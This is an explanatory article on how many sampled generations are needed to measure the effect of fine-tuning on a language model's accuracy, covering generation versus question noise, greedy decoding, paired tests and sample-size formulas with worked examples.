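# How many generations are needed to measure the effect of fine-tuning on a language model

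## What does the accuracy of a fine-tuned model estimate?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, such as solving arithmetic problems or answering medical questions. To find out whether the training helped, developers usually give the model the same test questions before and after, and compare the scores, meaning the shares of correct answers. But most models generate text partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Both scores, and the difference between them, are therefore estimates. How many answers a developer needs depends on what that difference is meant to estimate.

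### From probabilities to a graded answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the size of a typical vocabulary as 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

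Aboulalaâ compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. Each token takes up a piece of the line as long as its probability, so a token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of it, and the dart lands on the token that comes next. Sampling settings change the sizes of the pieces before the throw. The temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, the more likely one rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, at T = 0.5, and approaches 1 as T approaches 0. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold (often 0.9 or 0.95) and drops the rest.

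Greedy decoding, the limit of sampling as temperature approaches 0, always takes the most probable next token. Sampling from the model's probabilities rarely produces the same text. If the top token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, sampling follows the greedy path about once in 2,900 tries.

A generation is one complete answer sampled for one question. Each generation receives a grade of 1 or 0. For a mathematics problem, a short program can extract the final answer and compare it with the key, and for code it can run tests. Where no program can check the answer, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends checking such judges against human grades on a representative sample. Judges make mistakes, but the definitions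 here take the grade as given.

### What fine-tuning changes

A model's next-token probabilities come from its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on a small batch of examples. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights with new material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a set of example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates its own answers, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Both methods change the weights, and therefore the next-token probabilities and the output distribution, which is the set of probabilities of all possible answers to a question at stated sampling settings.

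Fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy while barely changing its next-token probabilities at most positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares these probabilities in the original Qwen2.5-32B and in versions trained with reinforcement learning, at every position in answers written by the trained versions. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and at more than 98% with another. Supervised fine-tuning changed noticeably more positions. When the team let the original model write but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with tokens from the trained model, this progressively recovered the gain in accuracy.

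Fine-tuning often has a small effect on accuracy. Bangera and Gupta (*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, 2026) tested a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, at 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of its reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the chance of a correct first answer rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. On a test of 200 questions, a gain of that size would mean six or seven more correct answers. Bangera and Gupta sampled 32 answers per problem at every checkpoint and 256 at five of them, whereas many evaluations sample only one.

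### Expected correctness and sampled accuracy

Fix a model, a prompt and the sampling settings. For question number i there is then a definite probability, p_i, that one generation is correct. It equals the total probability of all the answers that the grader would accept. For anything longer than a few tokens there are far too many possible answers to add up, so in practice p_i is unknown. Its average over a set of n questions is the expected correctness of the model on that set:

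expected correctness = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

An evaluator can observe sampled accuracy, which is the number of correct generations divided by nK when each of n questions gets K generations. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, treat each grade as the toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability p_i, which depends partly on the sampling settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a question as a mean plus a random part that averages zero. Under either description, sampled accuracy is right on average even when K = 1, although it varies more when K is small.

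This holds only if every generation comes from the distribution of interest. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shape what models know, defines accuracy as expected correctness under random sampling, but estimates it by averaging ten sampled answers and one greedy answer with equal weight. If p_i is 0.4 and the greedy answer is wrong, the expected value of this average is about 0.36. The bias is small, but repeating the procedure would not remove it.

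A toy example shows how misleading a small K can be. Suppose we know p_i for each of four questions, before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns show one possible outcome with a single generation per question.

| Question | p_i before | p_i after | Grade before (K = 1) | Grade after (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | correct | correct |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | correct | correct |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | correct | wrong |
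| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | wrong | wrong |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.60 | 75% | 50% |

Expected correctness rises from 50% to 60%, so the true change is +10 points. The observed change is −25 points, and it comes entirely from question 3, where the model improved most. Each of the two columns of grades has a probability of about one in five, so neither is unusual. Across all possible draws, a single pass over the four questions shows an improvement only 47% of the time, a tie 31% of the time, and a decline 22% of the time.

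Statisticians express this scatter as a standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. In the toy case, the standard error of the measured change is about 29 points, nearly three times the true change of 10 points (the next section gives the formula). The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If we repeated the measurement many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval around the observed −25 runs from −82 to +32. The rule is rough with only four questions, but the interval does contain the true +10. It is too wide to show whether fine-tuning raised or lowered accuracy.

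Real tests have more questions, so their scores vary less from run to run, but the variation is still large enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues ran four open models with 50 generations per question at temperature 0.7 and compared the best and worst single runs. On MuSR, a reasoning test of 756 questions, the gap for Qwen 2.5 7B was 8.3 points, about what chance alone would produce. They report a gap of 18.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. With independent draws on that test's 1,319 questions, the gap should be nearer 3 points, so the reported figure probably reflects a faulty run or a grading problem as well as sampling.

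### Three questions about one difference

Suppose a model scores 3 points higher after fine-tuning. People may take this as evidence on any of three matters.

We may want to know whether the model has changed on these particular questions. If we knew the p_i, as in the table, we could answer exactly. In practice, the only obstacle is generation noise, which arises because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. We can make this noise as small as we like by generating enough answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers this the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test whose questions are public or a list of open problems that somebody wants solved.

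The test usually represents a wider class of problems, and the aim is to find out whether the model has changed on questions of that kind. An equally good test could have contained different questions. In the toy case the gains on the individual questions are 0, 10, 20 and 10 points. A test with two questions like number 1 and none like number 3 would have shown a true change of 5 points instead of 10. This variation due to the choice of questions is question noise, and more generations on the original four questions would not reduce it. Wang gives an example with no generation noise, in which one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions. But a model's count would typically move by about 5 from one such set of 100 to the next, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence about true-or-false questions in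 general.

NIST, the US standards agency, gave these two targets separate names in its *New Report* of February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The same score therefore has two legitimate standard errors, and the one for generalized accuracy is larger. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Readers cannot tell which kind of accuracy an error bar refers to unless it is labeled.

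A developer choosing a training method wants to know whether the method causes the change, and what it would do if someone used it again. Training also has random elements, such as the order of the examples, so a second run of the same method could have left question 3 at 0.5 instead of 0.6. Measuring how much the outcome varies between runs requires repeating the training, because more generations or questions would only test the one model that the first run produced.

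### Why greedy accuracy is a different quantity

Generation noise comes from sampling answers at random. Greedy decoding gives each question one answer, so the score hardly changes from run to run, but it no longer estimates the model's expected correctness under sampling.

The simplest case is a true-or-false question that the model answers with one token. Greedy decoding then picks whichever option has more than half the probability, which amounts to rounding p_i to 0 or 1. If the four toy questions are of this type, greedy accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points, while expected correctness rises by only 10. The whole gain in greedy accuracy comes from p_3 rising above 0.5. If p_3 had stopped at 0.49, greedy accuracy would not have changed, although expected correctness would still have risen by about 7 points. Miller works out a case with many questions, where the p_i are spread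 evenly between one third and 1. Expected correctness is then two thirds, and greedy accuracy is three quarters.

The rounding rule does not hold for longer answers. A model may reach the right result through many different outputs, but greedy decoding produces only one, which may be wrong even when p_i is high. The size and direction of the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy then depend on the model and the test. In the 50-generation experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.5% greedy and 71.1% sampled on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but 24.8% greedy and 29.0% sampled on MuSR. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90.2% both ways on GSM8K.

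The gap between sampled and greedy accuracy can change during fine-tuning, so it does not always cancel out of a before-and-after comparison. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, scored the same fine-tuned checkpoints with both decoding rules on six mathematics benchmarks. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, training on the full data set raised the average from 53.6% to 56.6% with sampling and from 38.7% to 46.1% with greedy decoding, so the apparent gain was 3.0 points under one rule and 7.4 under the other. A rival method that skips unpromising training problems scored 0.6 points higher than full-data training when both were sampled, but 4.5 points lower when both were decoded greedily.

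That reversal is somewhat uncertain, because repeated training runs of the rival method varied by about 7 points under greedy decoding. The length limits also differed, with sampled answers allowed up to 32,768 tokens and greedy ones up to 12,288. The main cause that Jiang and colleagues identify is specific to greedy decoding, which led this model into repetitive loops that never reached an answer. For fine-tuned versions of another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the greedy and sampled averages differed by at most 1.7 points when both had the same length limit.

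Greedy decoding does not guarantee a repeatable score. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial model services return varying answers at temperature 0. One reason, mentioned in guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is that providers process requests in batches, which can affect the output. Wang notes that averaging over several generations reduces the noise without changing the mean, while lowering the temperature reduces the noise but also changes the mean. Greedy accuracy is the right measure for a model that users will run greedily, but if they will sample from it, the quantity of interest is expected correctness at the temperature they will use.

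## How fast does sampled accuracy approach expected correctness?

The typical error of sampled accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of generations, so halving it takes four times as many generations. For generalized accuracy, more generations cannot reduce the error below a floor that depends on how many questions the test has and how much they differ in difficulty.

### One question

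Take a single question that the model answers correctly with probability p. The grade is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. Its variance is the average squared distance from p. A correct answer lies 1 − p away and a wrong one lies p away, which gives

variance of one grade = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Now average the grades of K generations. If the generations are independent, their variances add up to K·p(1 − p), and dividing the sum of the grades by K divides its variance by K². The average therefore has variance p(1 − p)/K, and the standard error is the square root of that:

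standard error = √(p(1 − p)/K)

For a question with p = 0.3:

| K | Standard error | p ± 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | meaningless (the result is 0 or 1) |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.02 to 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

Ten generations can barely distinguish a question that the model nearly always fails from one that it gets right half the time. An evaluator needs about 320 generations for this question to estimate p to within 5 points with 95% confidence, and about 8,100 to estimate it to within 1 point. The error is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

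The formula assumes that generations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions with two models of 8 billion parameters, one trained to reason at length. They cut off a model's greedy answer at successive points, sampled many continuations from each point, and recorded the final answers. They then compared the answer distributions from separate batches of S continuations. Under independent sampling, the distance between batches should fall as 1/√S, giving a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.49 for two questions with 1,000 continuations at each point. Over the full set, it was −0.476 for the ordinary model and −0.484 for the reasoning model. At a slope of −0.476, quadrupling S cuts the distance by 48% instead of 50%.

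Bigelow and colleagues also found a way to use fewer samples. The distribution of outcomes hardly changes along most of an answer, but it jumps suddenly at a few "forking points". Their method locates the jumps and pools the counts from neighbouring points between them. With points four tokens apart, pooling made 5 continuations per point about as informative as 25 without it, and 30 about as informative as 100, but it gained nothing at 100 continuations. At the largest jumps it did slightly worse than the raw counts, and its nominal 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. The method suits research into where in an answer the outcome is settled, but not ordinary accuracy tests, which start every generation from the question and so have no neighbouring points to pool.

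### Many questions

For a fixed set of n questions with K generations each, the variances of the individual questions add up, and the squared standard error of the score is

[p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) + … + p_n(1 − p_n)] / (n²K)

This is the generation noise, and it gives the 29 points in the four-question example from the previous section. In that example, the sum in brackets is 0.66 before fine-tuning and 0.70 after, so with n = 4 and K = 1 the standard errors are 20 and 21 points. The variances of two separate measurements add when we subtract one from the other, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.203² + 0.209²), or about 0.29.

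An evaluator interested in generalized accuracy has to add question noise. Suppose that over the whole class of questions p has average μ and variance σ². The law of total variance splits the variance of a randomly drawn grade on a randomly drawn question into two parts: the average variance within a question, and the variance of p between questions. The average of p² is μ² + σ², so the average of p(1 − p) is μ − μ² − σ². From this Zhang and colleagues derive the variance of sampled accuracy:

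variance = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nK) + σ²/n

Sampling K generations for each of n questions divides the generation variance by nK but the question variance only by n. When K = 1, σ² cancels out and the total variance is μ(1 − μ)/n. A single run therefore gives a correct standard error for generalized accuracy, but it can't be used to estimate how much of that error more generations would remove.

Miller considers the case where the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then σ² is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, so generation noise makes up two thirds of the variance of a single run. With K generations, the variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 times its value at K = 1. The table gives the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, for a test of 1,000 questions.

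| K | Share of variance removed | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.65 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 3/5 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| no limit | 2/3 | 0 | 0.91 |

Going from 10 to 100 generations per question costs 90,000 extra generations. This cuts the error in benchmark accuracy by a factor of three, but the error in generalized accuracy only from 1.00 to 0.92 points. Miller's rule is to raise K until generation noise divided by K is much smaller than question noise, and then stop. (When the answer is a single token, the model's own probability for it can do the work of unlimited generations, which a later section covers.)

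The ratio of the two kinds of noise varies a great deal between real tests. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured it for agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search over several steps. They ran most models 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. Differences between questions accounted for 50% to 71% of single-run variance on FRAMES and 30% to 77% on GAIA. Unlimited generations per question would remove the rest of the variance. That is about 70% for GPT-4o on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, where it scored 6.6%, but only about a quarter for GPT-5 on the easier GAIA questions.

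If the total number of generations is fixed at B = nK, with n questions answered K times each, generation noise depends only on B, while question noise falls as n rises. For generalized accuracy, it is therefore best to use as many questions as possible and repeat them only when there are no more to add. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that with 400 generations, answering 100 questions 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than answering 10 questions 40 times each. They assume that question noise is five times generation noise, which is more than they measured in any of their experiments, but the reduction is still 65% when the two are equal.

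### Estimating the error from the grades

Nobody knows the p_i in practice, so the evaluator has to estimate the standard error from the grades. For generalized accuracy, Miller's method is to average the K grades for each question, take the standard deviation of the n question scores, and divide it by √n. The result includes both kinds of noise.

The standard error would be √(μ(1 − μ)/(nK)) if all nK grades were independent tosses of one coin. In the example with 1,000 questions and K = 100, this formula gives 0.16 points, which is slightly too large for benchmark accuracy (the correct value is 0.13) and almost six times too small for generalized accuracy (0.92). Mustahsan and colleagues include the formula in their recommendations, although they warn elsewhere in the same paper against pooling the answers.

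For benchmark accuracy, we need only the generation noise. It is better to estimate this noise from the grades on each question than from the standard deviation of the scores from K runs of the whole test. The whole-run method is common and unbiased, but very imprecise when K is small. If q_i is the share of correct generations on question i and n is the number of questions, the squared standard error of the overall score is approximately the average of q_i(1 − q_i), divided by n(K − 1). In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and 5 runs, the estimate from whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question-level grades.

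Wang also warns that an evaluator estimating question noise has to subtract leftover generation noise, which makes question scores differ even if every question is equally hard. For pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems with five generations each, skipping this correction left a typical error of about 70% in the estimated question noise. More questions would not have reduced this error, because the same bias affects every question.

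### Do real runs scatter as much as the formula predicts?

Besides the gaps between the best and worst single runs, Zhang and colleagues report each model's score and standard error over all 50 generations, which is enough to check their formula. The score and standard error determine σ², and subtracting σ² from μ(1 − μ) leaves the variance due to generation noise. The best and worst of 50 independent runs typically differ by about 4.5 times the standard error due to generation noise in one run. The last column below is calculated this way. Scores are in percent, with standard errors in parentheses.

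| Test (questions) | Model | Greedy | Sampled, K = 50 | Observed gap | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (12,187) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 (0.45) | 53.0 (0.36) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 (0.45) | 46.1 (0.39) | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.2 (0.82) | 90.2 (0.65) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.1 (0.95) | 85.6 (0.68) | 18.6 | 3.1 |
| IFEval (541) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.6 (1.92) | 71.2 (1.64) | 5.9 | 4.8 |
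| | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 (1.87) | 71.1 (1.51) | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| MuSR (756) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.2 (1.82) | 50.9 (0.98) | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 (1.65) | 29.0 (1.00) | 8.2 | 6.0 |

The formula fits Qwen and Ministral 8B well. Ministral's observed gaps were 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.1 on GSM8K, against expected gaps of 1.5 and 3.0. The formula fits Llama 3.1 8B very poorly on the two larger tests. On MMLU-Pro, the expected gap is about 1 point, but the observed gap was 10. The expected gap would be only 2.0 points even if all the questions were equally hard, which would maximize generation noise at that score. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also exceeds the expected gaps on the same tests, but by less, with observed gaps of 3.9 points against 0.8 expected on MMLU-Pro and 4.8 against 1.7 on GSM8K.

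So independent sampling cannot explain the Llama results, and Zhang and colleagues offer no other explanation. The cause could be a single faulty run, or a setting that changed between runs and shifted many answers at once. Wang, working with different data, also compared observed noise with expected noise, but found that Llama models served through the program vLLM varied less than they should, and suspected faulty settings. This comparison needs only the existing grades, and it is worth making before anyone interprets a difference between models.

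The benefit of 50 generations varies widely in these data. For Qwen on MuSR, the standard error for generalized accuracy falls from 1.82 points with one sampled run to 0.98 with 50. For the large Llama model on MMLU-Pro, it falls only from 0.44 to 0.40, because the model answers most questions there correctly either almost always or almost never.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, found that almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point over three runs. On a test of only 100 questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. These figures are plausible, since generation noise can produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points on a test of that size. However, a standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

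Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The gap between the best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the model, its settings and the agent program it ran in. For DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for such work, the standard deviation of its score across runs was 1.0 point in one agent program and 1.5 in another. The ceiling at its scores is about 2.1 points, so generation noise made up roughly a quarter of single-run variance in the first program and half in the second. In the noisier program, the model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once, but only 15.5% every time. More than a third of the tasks would thus give mixed results, which makes scores vary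 from run to run.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of generation noise, which comes from sampling. The uniform example shows why. Suppose the questions are true-or-false with one-token answers, and the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. Temperature 0 rounds each p_i to 0 or 1, as in the previous section.

| Variance per question | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
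|---|---|---|
| Generation noise | 1/6 | 0 |
| Question noise | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Total with K = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total with unlimited K | 1/12 | 1/4 |

The variance that more generations cannot remove has tripled, and the variance they can remove has fallen by the same amount, so a single run's estimate of generalized accuracy is exactly as uncertain as before. The average score happens to stay at 50% in this example. In Miller's case from the previous section, with p_i between one third and 1, the total variance of a single run falls slightly, from 2/9 to 3/16, but the average score also shifts, so the evaluator would have a slightly more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

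Wang found the same trade-off in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the total noise in comparisons between models was similar at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but it was mostly question noise at 0.2 and mostly generation noise at 0.8.

Even at temperature 0, runs vary somewhat, partly because of the batching mentioned in the previous section. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how batching can affect an answer. Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order may change with batch size. The same prompt can then get slightly different token probabilities at different times, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of an agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different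 strategies.

In their experiments, DeepSWE-preview's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs at both temperature 1 and temperature 0, but its average fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0. Qwen3-32B's standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature 0, though ten runs are weak evidence of a real increase. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, found a similar pattern with 30 runs per configuration. They tried three prompting strategies on three tests at temperatures 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, in some cases more. Some of these strategies make random choices of their own, so the result is better evidence about whole systems than about the models inside them.

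### Small tests

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent grades approximately follows a bell curve. With few grades, the approximation can fail. Small tests are common because good questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that CUAD, a test of reading legal contracts, has 510 documents and cost an estimated $2 million.

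Suppose a model answers 20 questions once each. If it gets 19 right, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 105%, which extends past the highest possible accuracy. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though the model could still fail on other questions. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from a real 20-question test of tool use. In their simulations, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed grades many times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

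A Bayesian interval avoids these problems. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how likely we consider each accuracy before seeing any data, and updates it with the grades. If the prior treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution after s correct answers out of N is Beta(1 + s, 1 + N − s). The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. It runs from 76% to 99% for 19 correct answers out of 20, and from 84% to 99.9% for 20 out of 20. The Wilson interval, an older formula that needs no prior, performed about as well in the simulations and has almost the same lower limit for 20 out of 20.

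The Beta formula is right for K generations of one question, or for one generation of each of n questions when the aim is to measure generalized accuracy. Applying it to all nK grades pooled together is wrong for the same reason that the pooled standard error is wrong. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that come in related groups, just as several generations of one question form a group. Among the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at all test sizes.

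In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) apply the Beta idea to each question separately and average the results. Their method treats the questions as fixed, so it measures uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. They ran 11 models 80 times on four sets of competition mathematics problems, ranked the models by all 80 trials, and measured how many trials it took before the ranking matched that final order and stayed there. They compared their method with Pass@k, a popular measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

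| Problem set | Mean trials until the ranking settles, Bayesian estimate | Same, best Pass@k measure |
|---|---|---|
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 | 48.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 | 69.5 |
| AIME 2025 | not settled by 80 | not settled by 80 |

The Bayesian estimate reaches the final ranking of models faster than Pass@k, but no faster than sampled accuracy. With a uniform prior, the estimate for a question with s correct answers out of K is (s + 1)/(K + 2). Averaged over all questions, this equals (K × sampled accuracy + 1)/(K + 2), which increases with sampled accuracy. The two methods therefore always rank models in the same order, as Hariri and colleagues prove. The Bayesian version also provides an interval that works well with few trials. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to Pass@k because the final ranking is based on average accuracy, which Pass@k doesn't measure.

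The number of trials needed to rank two models depends strongly on how close their expected correctness is. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with expected correctness of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 trials, the better model scored higher 84% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 trials, or nearly 6,000 generations per model, and the result would hold only for those 30 questions.

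They also suggest replacing the uniform prior with results from a related model, such as a base model's grades when evaluating its fine-tuned version. In simulations of updated models, a few old trials improved the early rankings, but too many made the later ones worse. Such a prior is unsuitable for measuring the effect of fine-tuning because it pulls the new model's score toward the old one. With ten old and ten new generations per question, the measured change is only about half the actual change.

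## How many generations does a before-and-after comparison need?

The difference between two scores is noisier than either score, because the variances of separate measurements add. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and fine-tuning may have changed accuracy by no more than that. A test that is large enough to score one model can therefore be too small to compare it with its fine-tuned version.

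### Comparing the models question by question

When both models answer the same questions, they share part of the noise. A test that happens to contain many hard questions lowers both scores, and most of this effect cancels in the difference. A paired comparison makes use of this. The evaluator subtracts the earlier score from the later one on each question, takes the standard deviation of the n differences, and divides it by √n to get the standard error. Miller gives the saving:

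paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × covariance / n

The covariance measures how far the two models' p_i rise and fall together from question to question. In the four-question example from the first section, the variance of p_i is 0.085 before fine-tuning and 0.065 after, so an unpaired comparison has question noise of 0.15 per question. Pairing makes this thirty times smaller, because the gains of 0, 10, 20 and 10 points have a variance of only 0.005. Pairing helps less in Miller's example, where the p_i of two models are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and it removes a third of the question noise. The p_i of a model and its fine-tuned version will usually be more strongly correlated than that.

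Pairing does not reduce generation noise, because the two models draw their answers independently. In the toy example, this noise contributes 0.34 to the variance per question when each model generates one answer. Pairing therefore lowers the total variance only from 0.49 to 0.345, which reduces the standard error by 16%. With ten generations per question from each model, pairing would reduce the standard error by 54%.

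With a single generation per question, the calculation uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If W of these went from wrong to right after fine-tuning and L went from right to wrong, the difference between the models is about (W − L)/√(W + L) standard errors from zero. Wang shows that the bootstrap and the sign test, two other common methods, give nearly the same answer.

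Suppose a model gets about half of 500 questions right, and 10 more after fine-tuning. In an unpaired comparison, this gain of 2 points is only 0.6 standard errors, which is not evidence of an improvement. If the model got 30 questions right that it had previously missed, and missed 20 that it had previously got right, the paired figure is 1.4, still short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If those counts were 12 and 2, the figure would be 2.7, and the same 2 points would be fairly good evidence of an improvement.

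*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies McNemar's test, an exact version of this count, to a Llama 3.1 8B model that engineers had modified to cost less to run. The test detected a small accuracy loss with a p-value of 0.000017, although the separate standard errors of the two scores were too large to show it.

The share of flips also determines how small a change the test can detect. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) calculates that a test with 500 questions can detect a change of about 4.0 points if 10% of the grades flip, and 2.8 points if 5% do. In its 16 comparisons of original models with compressed ones, the largest change was a drop of 3.2 points, which falls between the two. The experimenters had not recorded the flips, so they could not tell whether their test could detect a drop of that size.

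Sampling at ordinary temperatures produces many more flips than that, even when the model has not changed. On a question with p = 0.5, two generations from the same model disagree half the time. If every question were like this, a comparison on 500 questions, with one generation per question from each model, could not reliably detect a change smaller than 8.9 points.

### Miller's sample-size formula

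Miller brings these quantities together in one formula for the number of questions. Write A for the model before fine-tuning and B for the model after:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + g_A/K_A + g_B/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent questions, and δ is the smallest true difference that the evaluator wants to detect.
- α is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. At the usual 5%, z_{α/2} is 1.96.
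- β is the chance of missing a true difference of size δ. At the usual 20%, z_β is 0.84, and the test has a power of 80%.
- ω² is the variance of the true gain from question to question, which is the question noise that remains after pairing.
- g_A and g_B are the averages of p_i(1 − p_i) for the two models, which is the generation noise of a single answer. K_A and K_B are the numbers of generations per question.

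The derivation takes two steps. To count as significant, a measured difference has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a true difference δ to pass that threshold 80% of the time, it must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So δ has to be 2.80 standard errors, and squaring both sides and solving for n gives the formula. Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable difference of a test that already exists:

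δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + g_A/K_A + g_B/K_B) / n)

Miller's first example assumes no generation noise and an ω² of 1/9, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. He concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. With generation noise of 1/6 for each model and one generation per question, the same formula would give almost 3,900.

His second example has 198 questions with the same noise. Raising K from 1 to 10 for both models reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited generations would reduce it only to 6.6 points, because more generations do not reduce ω². Even then, the test could not reliably detect a gain of 3 points on questions of this kind.

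The definition of n requires independence, but many tests include several questions about one text, and a model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error of a single score was three times as large as the ordinary formula gives. The formula can also understate the standard error of a difference if fine-tuning helps with some passages and not others. If it gave a third of the true value, the evaluator would need nine times as many questions as planned.

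### A fixed set of questions

For benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, ω² drops out of the formula. With the same K for both models, what remains is

nK = 7.85 × (g_A + g_B) / δ²

The left side is the number of generations per model. If fine-tuning raises every p_i from 0.50 to 0.53 on a set of 100 questions, then g_A is 0.25, g_B is 0.2491, and δ is 0.03, which gives about 4,350 generations per model, or 44 per question. The required number grows with 1/δ², so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many generations.

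| True change, from 50% | Generations per model | Per question, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 4 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 16 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 44 |
| 1.5 points | 17,400 | 175 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 393 |

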